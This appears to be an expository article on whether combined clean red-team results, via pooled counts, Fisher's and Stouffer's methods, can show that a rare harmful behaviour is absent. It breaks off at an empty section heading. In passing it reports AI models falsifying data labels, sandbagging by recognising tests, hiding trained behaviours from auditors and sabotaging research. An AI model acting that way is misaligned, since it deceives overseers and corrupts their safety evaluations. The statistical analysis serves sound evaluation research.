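# Combining independent red-team results on rare harmful behaviours: do Fisher's method and counting significance give valid evidence of absence?

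## What a clean red-team result records

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before malicious attackers do. In AI, a red team tries to make a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants) do something its developer does not want, such as explain how to build a weapon, leak private data or secretly sabotage a task. Both developers and outside evaluators, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), red-team models before release. Developers publish many of the findings in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model.

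Red teams often report that they looked for a behaviour and did not see it. When several teams report this about the same rare behaviour, a reader may want to combine their results. Two possible tools are Fisher's method, the best-known way to combine separate statistical tests, and counting significance, a measure physicists use for experiments that count rare events. Whether either one can show that a behaviour is absent, or at least rarer than some stated rate, depends first on what each clean result contains.

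Some clean red-team results are reported only in words. In September 2026, Anthropic summed up one part of its testing of the model Claude Fable 5.1 by writing that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards. Other clean results include the number of failures and the number of runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the evaluation group Apollo Research gave the model Astra a simulated research task with data to label. Astra falsified labels 17 times in 10,000 runs of the basic version. Apollo found no false labels in another 20,000 runs, in which the prompt also explained what harm inaccurate data would do.

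### Suites, judges and trials

Much red-teaming relies on a suite, a set of test prompts or scenarios that one team runs with one scoring rule. AdvBench, a popular public suite, consists of 520 harmful requests. The alternative is a campaign, in which a person or an attacking model adapts each probe to the earlier answers.

Red teams also have to decide which responses count as harmful. People cannot read tens of thousands of transcripts, so teams give most of the work to an automated judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions. These judges can disagree substantially. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight of them on identical outputs. Of the same 520 responses from Meta's Llama 3 model, the HarmBench classifier counted 1.9% as successful attacks, OpenAI's moderation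 classifier counted 7.7% and a human annotator counted 5.0%.

For a clean result, the errors that matter most are the misses. Across two models, the annotator in that study labelled 48 responses as successful attacks. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of them and OpenAI's missed 35. With a miss rate like HarmBench's, a suite that drew out two harmful responses would still come back clean about one time in five, if the misses are independent. (The labels come from a single annotator, so these rates are a rough guide at best.)

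A reported zero can also include transcripts that were flagged at first and later judged to be false alarms. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research, and report "no instances of research sabotage". Their LLM judge flagged a small share of the transcripts. The researchers read a subset of these and decided that all of them were false positives, mostly cases where the model had a reasonable justification for a sub-optimal choice. The published zero is therefore a count after human review, and it depends on the reviewers' judgement as well as the LLM judge's.

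Whether a result is clean also depends on how severe an output must be to count. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's past coding tasks with Astra, to simulate ordinary use rather than to red-team the model, and an automated monitor graded the model's behaviour on a severity scale from 0 to 4. The result is clean if only severity 4 counts, because Astra received no flags at that level. It received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, and flags at severity 1 or 2 on 13.62% of the tasks.

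The denominator, the number of trials, is just as easy to get wrong. A trial is one unit of testing that either produces a harmful event or doesn't, and it can be a prompt, a sampled response or a whole campaign. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Of 328 held-out prompts, four drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate the rate per prompt, but not the rate per response, which is what a user would encounter. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

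Once the trial is fixed, the harm rate θ is the true probability of a harmful event per trial. Here, a behaviour is rare when θ is so small that a suite of ordinary size will often miss it. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no harmful outputs on 520 independent prompts 59.4% of the time. With a harm rate of 1 in 100, this would happen only 0.5% of the time.

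### The upper limit after zero events

A clean result cannot show that θ is zero, but it does make high values of θ hard to believe, and the exact trade-off takes one line of algebra. Suppose a team runs N independent trials, all with the same harm rate θ. Each trial passes without harm with probability 1 − θ, so the whole run is clean with probability (1 − θ)^N. The higher the harm rate, the less likely a clean run. To find where "unlikely" begins, set that probability equal to a small number, by convention 0.05, and solve for θ:

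(1 − θ)^N = 0.05, which gives θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

This value is the 95% upper limit. Any higher harm rate would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. If the test were repeated many times, a limit computed this way would fall below the true harm rate in at most 5% of repetitions, whatever that rate is. The 95% is not the probability that this model's harm rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability would also require assumptions about how likely various harm rates were before the test.

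Taking logarithms gives a shortcut, because the equation becomes N × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is very close to −θ, so the upper limit is about 3/N. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 paper on interpreting zero numerators in the medical journal *JAMA*. For a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts, the rule gives 1 in 173 and the exact formula gives 1 in 174. For Apollo's 20,000 clean runs, the limit is about 1 in 6,700.

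That last limit applies only to the version of the task in which the prompt explained the harm. If Astra had falsified labels there at the rate Apollo saw in the basic version, 17 in 10,000, Apollo would have expected to find about 34 false labels, but it found none. The explanation evidently changed the model's behaviour, so the zero result cannot be applied to the basic version. Apollo also found that Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, doing so in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this, and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

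When the count is not zero, the upper limit is likewise the harm rate at which the probability of seeing that count or fewer is 5%. With one event in N trials, it is the θ that solves (1 − θ)^N + Nθ(1 − θ)^(N−1) = 0.05. The lower limit is the harm rate at which the probability of seeing that count or more is 5%. Together the limits form the Clopper-Pearson interval, named after C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson, who published the method in 1934. For Apollo's 17 false labels in 10,000 runs, the interval is about 0.10% to 0.27% when each limit is set at 2.5% instead of 5%.

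That two-ended interval splits the 5% into 2.5% for each end, even after a clean run. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, with each sampled response as a trial. The 95% upper limit after N clean trials is then about 3.7/N, rather than the one-sided 3/N. For 3,000 clean trials, the one-sided limit is 1 in 1,000 and the two-sided limit is 1 in 813. The lower end is zero after any clean run, and a safety claim concerns only the upper end, so the one-sided limit is the natural choice here.

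### How much developers disclose

All of this needs only the number of events and the number of trials, but published documents have seldom included both. Kaur looked at nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, covering models from GPT-4 and Llama 2 to Claude Opus 4. Only one measured outcome came with exact counts of both events and trials for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the nine included the information needed to judge how far the trials depended on one another, as they would if many prompts were paraphrases of the same request.

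Kaur calls this review preliminary, and the documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so it describes somewhat older practice. The Astra card is better in places, with exact counts for several tests. But it also repeats UK AISI's finding of "no instances" of Astra sabotaging safety research without giving the number of attempts, and Souly and colleagues' case study of four earlier models gives no exact count of trials either. Readers cannot compute an upper limit from such findings.

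None of the evaluations described above combines p-values from separate suites either. Kaur deliberately considers only the weight of a single source of evidence and leaves open how to combine several. These sources therefore don't establish what a handful of clean results prove together, and readers who want to know will have to do the calculation themselves.

### Five clean suites

Suppose five teams test the same model for the same harmful behaviour. Each team has its own suite of 600 prompts and takes one response per prompt, so each prompt is one trial. No team records a harmful event. The developer wants to claim that the harm rate is below a threshold rate, θ0, of 1 in 1,000.

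The most direct way to combine the results is to pool all the prompts into one sample of N = 3,000 trials. If the harm rate were exactly at the threshold θ0, the expected number of harmful events would be λ = θ0N = 3, but the teams saw none.

A significance test answers this by starting from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the data are supposed to put under pressure. In most research the null hypothesis is that nothing is there. Here it has to be the reverse, that the harm rate is at or above the threshold, because only then does rejecting it support the safety claim. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. "Extreme" in this case means few harmful events, and no count is lower than zero. So the p-value is simply the chance of a clean run at the threshold rate: 0.999^3,000, or 0.0497. (Harm rates above the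 threshold would make a clean run less likely still, so the threshold is the right place to do the calculation.)

The Poisson distribution gives nearly the same figure. It closely approximates the total number of events when there are many independent trials and each has only a small chance of an event. If the expected count is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k events is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, so the probability of seeing none is e^(−λ). With λ = 3, that is 0.0498. Because the distribution depends only on λ, this figure applies both to 3,000 trials at a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and to 30,000 trials at 1 in 10,000.

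| Result | Trials (N) | Expected count (λ) | p-value | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suite, no events | 600 | 0.6 | 0.55 | about 1 in 200 |
| Five suites pooled, no events | 3,000 | 3 | 0.050 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Five suites pooled, one event | 3,000 | 3 | 0.20 | about 1 in 630 |

Each suite alone provides very little evidence for this claim, because a model exactly at the threshold would pass it more than half the time. Only the pooled count brings the upper limit down to about 1 in 1,000, and it does so by a very small margin. At this threshold, it takes at least 2,995 clean trials to bring the p-value below 0.05, so the result would no longer qualify if six of the 3,000 prompts turned out to be duplicates. One harmful event in any suite would quadruple the p-value.

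Pooling is also the most favourable way to analyse these data. It assumes that the 3,000 trials are independent, that the five suites share one harm rate, that the judges would have caught a harmful event, and that each team settled on 600 prompts before seeing any answers. Fisher's method would start from five separate p-values of 0.55 instead of the total count, but it also needs the five tests to be independent. It is hard to know when real red-team results meet these conditions closely enough to make the 0.050 believable.

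## What evidence of absence requires

The p-value of 0.050 for the five clean suites came from a null hypothesis that red-team reports seldom spell out, namely that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher. Under a different null hypothesis, the same 3,000 clean answers give a p-value of 1. It therefore matters which of these statements a team is making:

- "We found nothing." This is a record of the test, and it can be true after a careful search or a careless one.
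- "We could not reject that the harm rate is zero." This is the result of a significance test, but every clean run produces it, however short.
- "We rejected that the harm rate is θ0 or more." This is a conclusion about the model. It supports absence, but only down to θ0.

Souly and colleagues reported "no instances of research sabotage" in their test. To draw a conclusion about the model from this result, a reader needs to know what result the same test would have produced if the model had been unsafe.

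### Why clean suites cannot support a rate of zero

A red team's usual null hypothesis is that the harm rate, θ, is exactly zero. The p-value is then the probability, if θ = 0, of seeing at least as many harmful events as the team saw. If a test suite produces no harmful events, the p-value is 1 regardless of how many prompts the suite contains, because every possible result has zero or more events.

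Combining the suites with Fisher's method does not provide evidence of absence. The method multiplies the p-values together and calculates how often a product at least that small would occur if every null hypothesis were true. Each of the five clean suites has a p-value of 1, so their product is 1. No product can be larger, so the combined p-value is also 1. It would still be 1 after a hundred more clean suites, so it cannot measure how strongly the testing supports safety.

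If the judge makes no mistakes, a single harmful event refutes the null hypothesis that the harm rate θ is zero, because no such event could occur if θ were zero. This null hypothesis is therefore reasonable for a team trying to prove that a model is dangerous, but useless for a developer trying to prove that it isn't.

Medical researchers have long made the same mistake with "negative" trials, those that show no statistically significant difference between treatments. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared the drug octreotide with an injection treatment for bleeding veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With so few, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. By the usual convention, the chance is also 5% when there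 is no difference, so the result was almost no help in distinguishing the two cases. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Altman and Bland also show how tallying negative results can go wrong. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had statistically significant results on their own, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. The 19 non-significant results were therefore not evidence that the drugs failed. They recommend looking at the size of the effect and its confidence interval, because p-values can easily mislead when risks are small.

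### Reversing the null hypothesis

Drug regulators have a standard way to test for the absence of a difference. Before the trial, the researchers choose a margin, which is the largest difference they will tolerate. Their null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large, and they try to reject it. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) covers two versions of this design. In an equivalence test, the whole confidence interval has to lie between a lower and an upper margin, because a new drug that is much stronger than the old one is not equivalent either. In a non-inferiority test, the interval only has to stay on the right side of one margin. Researchers can use this test to show, for example, that a treatment does not cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of a side effect.

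The safety claim about the five suites is of this one-sided kind, with θ0 as the margin, because a harm rate far below 1 in 1,000 is not a problem. The main difference is that a drug trial usually compares two groups of patients, while the red teams compare one model with a fixed number. EMA's convention is also stricter, because it uses a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves only a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring a treatment non-inferior. The five suites would fail that standard, since 0.050 is twice the allowed p-value. They would need 3,688 clean prompts instead of 3,000.

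The margin θ0 has to be based on what harm rate is tolerable, not on the test results. If users make a million requests a day like the ones in the suites, a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 means about a thousand harmful answers a day, and someone has to decide whether that is tolerable. If a developer instead set θ0 just above the upper limit after seeing the results, the test would still be statistically valid, because a 95% upper limit already rejects every rate above it. But the developer would have shown only that the harm rate is below θ0, not that the model is safe enough.

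### How far a clean result favours safety

A p-value gives the probability of a clean run if the model is unsafe, but leaves out how probable a clean run would be if the model were safe. The likelihood account of evidence uses both probabilities. It measures how strongly a clean run favours safety by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean run if the model is safe divided by its probability if the model is unsafe.

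The philosopher Elliott Sober uses likelihood ratios in this way in his 2009 paper *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*. His main example is the search for fossils of intermediate forms between two species. Finding one is strong evidence that the species share an ancestor. Failing to find one is usually very weak evidence against it, because few animals leave fossils and the search could easily have missed them even if the common ancestor existed. On this view, absence of evidence counts as evidence of absence in proportion to how surprising the absence would be if the thing existed, so the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is too strong.

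Kaur works this out for a suite of 520 prompts. Suppose an unsafe model has a harm rate of 0.001 and a safe one has a rate of 0.0005. The chance of a clean run is 59.4% for the unsafe model, as before, and 77.1% for the safe one. Dividing the first by the second gives Kaur's figure of 0.77, so a clean run favours safety by a factor of about 1.30 (1/0.77). Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of "unsafe" from 50% to about 44%.

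Likelihood ratios from independent tests can be combined by multiplying them. At the same two rates, each of the five 600-prompt suites gives a ratio of 1.35 in favour of safety. Together they give 1.35^5, or about 4.5, the same as a single suite of 3,000 prompts would give. If the prior odds were even, the probability that the model is unsafe would fall from 50% to 18%.

The strength of this evidence depends heavily on what "safe" means. If a safe model never does harm, it is certain to pass, and the same 3,000 clean prompts favour safety over a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 by a factor of 1/0.0497, or about 20. Any other definition of "safe" gives a smaller factor. A reader who takes a p-value of 0.050 to mean odds of 20 to 1 is therefore assuming that a safe model never does harm.

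Kaur also gives a rule for how large the factor should be, based on the prior odds and on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, the factor in favour of safety must be at least 100. If an unsafe model has a harm rate of 0.001 and a safe one has a rate of 0.0005, that takes 9,204 clean prompts. The number grows in inverse proportion to the harm rates, so for much rarer harms it exceeds what any team can run.

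Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, disputes that likelihoods capture how scientists use failed searches. He argues that researchers who study the distant past appeal to missing evidence even when they had little reason to expect any. He thinks this is warranted because it helps them investigate related hypotheses, such as why the evidence might be missing. That is a good reason for a red team to follow up a clean result with better tests. But it doesn't give the developer a number to compare with a threshold, and for a rare harm the likelihood ratio from an ordinary suite remains close to 1.

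### One harmful output against a clean sheet

For the same 520 prompts, Kaur finds that one harmful output favours "unsafe" by 1.54, which is stronger evidence than the 1.30 in favour of "safe" from finding no harmful outputs. At higher harm rates, finding no harmful outputs is the stronger evidence.

Suppose a model produces harmful outputs at rate θ if it is unsafe and θ/2 if it is safe. For small rates, N clean trials favour safety by a factor of about e^(Nθ/2). If one trial instead produces a harmful output, that output is twice as likely under the unsafe rate, but the other trials still favour safety by nearly e^(Nθ/2), so the full result favours "unsafe" by a factor of about 2 × e^(−Nθ/2). The two results are equally strong evidence when e^(Nθ/2) = 2 × e^(−Nθ/2), which gives θ = ln 2/N, or about 0.69/N. With 520 prompts, this is 1.33 in 1,000. If θ is lower, one harmful output is stronger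 evidence that the model is unsafe than an entirely clean result is that it is safe, and if θ is higher, the reverse is true.

Kaur uses this to defend benchmarks, and points out that at a harm rate of 1 in 100, finding no harmful outputs is 1.4 times as strong evidence as finding one. But at that rate both results favour safety. An unsafe model with a rate of 1 in 100 should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts and a safe one between two and three, so a single harmful output suggests the model is safe. One harmful output is neutral at twice the crossing rate, or about 2.7 in 1,000, and favours safety at higher rates. Finding none is stronger evidence for safety than finding one is against it only at rates between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000.

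With 3,000 prompts, the crossing rate falls to about 1 in 4,300, well below the running example's threshold of 1 in 1,000. If one of the five suites had produced a harmful output, the combined result would still have favoured a rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by a factor of about 2.2, but it would not have been enough to reject the threshold rate.

All of this concerns how often a model does harm. If the claim is that the model cannot produce some output at all, one reproduced example is almost enough to refute it, and no number of prompts that fail to produce the output can support it as strongly.

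### Detection power

Detection power is the probability that a test finds at least one harmful event, given a harm rate θ. With N independent trials, it is 1 − (1 − θ)^N. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, one 600-prompt suite has 45% power, and all five together have 95%. At 1 in 10,000, the five suites together have only 26% power, so they would usually miss the behaviour.

A test should also give a safe model a good chance of passing, and the five suites are rather poor at this. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 2,000, half the threshold, would complete all 3,000 prompts without a harmful event only 22% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, the chance rises to 74%. Requiring zero harmful events keeps the test short, but many acceptable models will fail it. A test with about 19,500 prompts that allowed up to 12 harmful events would pass the model at half the threshold about 81% of the time and a model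 at the threshold no more than 5% of the time.

Many discussions of benchmarks are about the power to tell two models apart, which requires far more prompts. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. Rejecting a rate of 1% for a single model takes only 299 prompts with no harmful response, so a suite that is far too small to rank models can still support a claim about one of them.

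### Elicitation rates

The calculations so far have assumed that the harm rate depends only on the model. Kaur argues that it also depends on the test procedure, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker the test represents and how the team samples responses. A bland set of prompts and an expert attacker will get very different rates from the same model.

Kaur therefore replaces the two harm rates with two elicitation rates. Let qU be the probability that one trial of the procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and qS the probability that it does so from a safe one. A trial that elicits no harm then favours safety by a factor of (1 − qS)/(1 − qU). This works for a fixed list of prompts, and also for an adaptive campaign if the whole campaign counts as one trial.

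Suppose a campaign brings out harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A clean campaign is then 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Kaur expresses such factors in bits, where each bit doubles the odds, so a factor of 9 is 3.17 bits. If unsafe models produced harm at a rate of 0.001 per prompt and safe ones at 0.0005, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence. But if the campaign also brings out harm in 90% of safe models, the ratio is 0.1/0.1 = 1, or zero bits, because a clean result is equally likely with either kind of model.

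| Clean result | qU | qS | Factor favouring safety | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1.3 | 0.38 |
| 3,000 prompts (the five suites) | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| One campaign | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Five campaigns | 0.90 | 0.85 | 7.6 | 2.92 |
| One campaign | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |

Kaur's campaign rates are illustrations, not measurements of real red teams, but they show why a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a clean result strong evidence of absence. Five clean campaigns with rates of 0.90 and 0.85 together provide weaker evidence than one with rates of 0.90 and 0.10.

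A low elicitation rate can greatly weaken the evidence in the running example. Suppose the test has only a one-in-five chance of eliciting each harm the model would have done in real use. At a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the teams should expect 0.6 harmful events in 3,000 prompts instead of 3. The p-value rises from 0.050 to 0.55, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. Five suites with this weakness provide no more evidence than one suite without it. If the judge also misses 21 of every 48 harmful responses, as the HarmBench classifier did in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the limit rises further, to about 1 in 110.

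That calculation assumes that each prompt has an independent one-in-five chance of eliciting the behaviour. The evidence is weaker if the procedure as a whole has a one-in-five chance of ever working on this model, perhaps because the behaviour needs a trigger that most test designers would not think of. In that case an unsafe model passes at least 80% of the time, however many prompts the teams run, and a clean result can never favour safety by a factor of more than 1/0.8, or 1.25.

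### Positive controls

A team can learn the elicitation rate by running exactly the same test on a positive control, a model known to have the behaviour. Sober's paper discusses an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington that shows why this is necessary. If a fishing net has holes that let small fish escape, a catch without small fish is no evidence about how many are in the lake. Using a positive control is like putting some small fish in the water and checking that the net holds them.

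Drug regulators call this property assay sensitivity. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10, defines it as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The guideline also applies the idea to side effects. If a side effect is equally common in patients on a new drug and patients on a placebo, researchers still need to know that the trial would have detected a difference if the drug did cause it. They should ordinarily include a third group who take a drug that does cause it. The equivalent in red-teaming would be to test the target model alongside one model that has the behaviour, to estimate qU, and one that doesn't, to estimate qS.

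If a third group isn't feasible, it is sometimes enough to show that similar past trials regularly detected such effects and that the new trial was equally well run. The FDA warns that this approach fails for conditions such as depression, where effective drugs often do no better than a placebo in individual trials.

The guideline also points out that because most errors blur differences, sloppy work hurts researchers who want to show a difference and helps those who want to show none. According to EMA, poor assay sensitivity raises the chance of wrongly concluding that two treatments are equivalent, but not the chance of wrongly concluding that one is superior. A developer who hopes for a clean result has the same incentive as researchers who want to show no difference, because dull prompts and a lenient judge both make a clean result more likely.

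Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides some figures from auditing research. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties, and not to confess when asked. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, in which a second model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Even if the agent never raised a false alarm, a failed run would favour the absence of a hidden behaviour by a factor of only 1.6 with ordinary chat and 2.4 with the best tool.

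The agent in AuditBench had to work out what it was looking for, so a red team that targets one named behaviour might do better. But success varied widely with the behaviour and with how the target was trained. Giving the agent summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool, raised the number of runs in which it identified excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but cut its successes on a behaviour concerning animal welfare from 60 to 37. The best tool succeeded in 82.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, even after the strongest training against confession. It helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared after the same training. An elicitation rate measured on an easy control can therefore greatly overstate the rate for a harder target.

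The controls also need checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set minimum standards for 13 AuditBench models before using them in its experiments. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at a rate at least 20 percentage points higher than an ordinary model's. Only seven passed. If a red team had tested one of the other six and found nothing, it would have been hard to tell whether the test or the control was at fault.

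A good positive control can change what a null result means. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, studied audits that look for leaked benchmark questions by checking whether a model does better on the original wording than on a paraphrase. As a positive control, they deliberately leaked questions to four models. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on the leaked wording, but also by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. The audit could detect only the difference of about 6 points. They estimated that it missed 76% of the effect (interval 50% to 113%). Without the control, a reader might have taken a null result from this audit as good evidence that nothing had leaked.

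In 2026, Anthropic reported a similar test of its pre-deployment audit, which suggested that the audit would catch current Claude models if they were "overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic". This is useful evidence about overt sabotage, but it may not apply to a model that sabotages one task in 1,000, or only when it believes no one is watching. Kaur makes a related point about models that recognise tests and behave well during them. If the target does this and the control doesn't, the measured elicitation rate is too high, and the clean result is weaker evidence of absence than the formula implies.

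Clean results also make it harder to build a good automated grader. Souly and colleagues found theirs challenging to tune because they had no confirmed cases of sabotage to tune it on. Controls that reliably misbehave would supply such cases.

Finally, control runs give only an estimate of the elicitation rate. If a test catches a control in 10 out of 10 independent runs, the one-sided 95% lower limit on that rate is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. A cautious team would use 74% rather than 100%, which in the running example would weaken the upper limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 740. Because each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined statement would have at least 90% confidence, not 95%.

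### The premises behind a claim of absence

Any argument from clean results to the absence of a behaviour, whichever formula it uses, needs these premises:

1. The analysis tests the reversed null hypothesis, that the harm rate is θ0 or more, and there is some reason to care about that particular θ0.
2. The teams know their detection power. This includes the elicitation rate and the judge's misses, as well as the number of prompts.
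3. The trials are independent, or the analysis allows for the ways in which they aren't. Two suites of 600 prompts that have 300 in common contain 900 different prompts, not 1,200.
4. The teams fixed the number of trials in advance, or used a method that remains valid when they decide as they go. A team that keeps extending a test until the p-value drops below 0.05 has more than a 5% chance of getting there with an unsafe model.
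5. The distribution of tested inputs matches the one in the claim.

The last premise is easy to overlook because a larger sample does not help to meet it. A clean run puts an upper limit on the average harm rate only for the kinds of prompts in the test. If harmful answers come only from a type of request that the suites leave out, the harm rate in real use could be anything. Kaur compared two popular suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the suite prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The suites are supposed to resemble attacks and the queries came mostly from ordinary use, so this difference does not make them bad suites. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

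A claim about the worst a determined attacker could achieve is even harder to support, because the attacker chooses the prompts and has no reason to choose typical ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour found in an assessment as only a lower bound on the worst possible harm, and says that established evaluation methods cannot provide high-confidence assurance about worst-case risks. The upper limit of 1 in 1,000 from the five suites applies to the average rate across prompts, so a single prompt could still produce the harmful output every time.

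## Fisher's and Stouffer's methods applied to clean results

Even if all five premises hold for the five clean suites, the strength of the evidence depends on how an analyst combines the results. The pooled count gives a p-value of 0.050, but it requires each team to disclose how many trials it ran and how many harmful events it saw. Fisher's and Stouffer's methods need only one p-value from each team, so they are attractive when teams have run different kinds of test or disclose little else. Both are good at detecting a signal that appears only weakly in each of several teams' results, but they lose most of the evidence when the results are clean and the null hypothesis is reversed.

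### How the two methods work

Both methods rely on p-values being uniformly distributed when the null hypothesis is true, meaning that they are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds when a test measures something continuous, such as a reaction time, because the most extreme 5% of results have p-values up to 0.05, the most extreme 30% have p-values up to 0.30, and so on.

*Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (Cousins, 2008) traces Fisher's method to the 1932 edition of a textbook by Ronald Fisher. Fisher considered independent tests of which "few or none can be claimed individually as significant", although their p-values are lower overall than chance would usually make them. He measured the overall evidence by multiplying the p-values together. The remaining problem is to work out how small the product has to be to be surprising.

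Logarithms solve this, because they turn the product into a sum. If p is uniform, the chance that −2 ln p exceeds some number x is the chance that p is below e^(−x/2), which is simply e^(−x/2). This is the chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. (A chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom describes the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables.) When independent chi-square variables are added together, their degrees of freedom add up too. So for k independent tests,

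−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom if every null hypothesis is true. The combined p-value is the probability that such a variable is at least as large as the observed sum.

The second method comes from a footnote in *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study in which the sociologist Samuel Stouffer and colleagues asked whether soldiers with a better attitude were more likely to be promoted. It converts each p-value into a Z-value, the point on the standard normal curve that has a probability of p above it. A p-value of 0.05 becomes Z = 1.64, a p-value of 0.5 becomes zero, and anything above 0.5 becomes negative. If p is uniform, Z has a standard normal distribution. The sum of k independent Z-values then has a variance of k and a standard deviation of √k, so

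Z = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₖ) / √k

is again standard normal, and the analyst can turn it back into a p-value.

Stouffer's method also makes it easy to give larger studies more weight. The analyst multiplies each Z-value by a weight, adds up the results and divides by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The weight is often the square root of the study's number of observations, so a study four times as large gets twice the weight. Geneticists use this version to combine studies of different sizes, as in *Computationally efficient meta-analysis of gene-based tests using summary statistics* (2025).

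### Finding harm that is present

Suppose three teams test a model with an automated judge that raises one false alarm per suite on average. These false alarms are the background, the flags that would appear even if the model never misbehaved. Each team sees three flags. If there is only background, the chance of three or more flags in a suite is 0.080, so no team has a significant result.

Together the results look much less like chance. Fisher's sum is −2 × 3 × ln 0.080, or about 15.1, which gives a p-value of about 0.019 under a chi-square distribution with 6 degrees of freedom. For Stouffer's method, each p-value becomes Z = 1.40, and the combined Z is 3 × 1.40/√3, or 2.43, which gives a p-value of about 0.008. Each result is good evidence against the global null, the hypothesis that all the combined null hypotheses are true, but neither identifies which suites contain real misbehaviour.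 Adding up the flags gives a still smaller p-value of 0.004, the probability of nine or more flags when three are expected.

Stouffer's method gave the smaller p-value here because the three results were alike. Cousins quotes a rule of thumb from the psychologists Richard Darlington and Andrew Hayes that Stouffer's method tends to give the more significant result when the p-values are similar, and Fisher's when they vary widely. If one team had a p-value of 0.001 and the other two had 0.5, Fisher's method would give 0.011 and Stouffer's 0.037.

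### The result for the five clean suites

Under the reversed null hypothesis, each clean suite of 600 prompts has a p-value of 0.549. Each suite adds −2 ln 0.549 = 1.2 to Fisher's sum, so the sum for the five suites is 6.0. A chi-square variable with 10 degrees of freedom is at least that large with probability 0.815, which is the combined p-value.

Stouffer's method is only slightly better. A p-value of 0.549 becomes Z = −0.123, and the sum of five of these divided by √5 is −0.274, which gives a combined p-value of 0.608. Weights make no difference because the suites are all the same size.

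Five clean suites are stronger evidence of safety than one, because a model at the threshold rate would pass all five only 5% of the time, as the pooled count shows. The figures above, taken at face value, would imply the opposite.

The error comes from the last step of Fisher's method. The product of the five p-values is 0.549^5, or 0.050, which is exactly the pooled p-value. Fisher's method then finds the probability that five uniform p-values would have a product at least that small. This probability is 81.5%, because five numbers between 0 and 1 usually have a small product. But the p-values of these suites are not uniform. None can be below 0.549, so the product can be as low as 0.050 only if all five suites are clean, which happens 5% of the time at the threshold rate.

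### The harms that Fisher's formula adds

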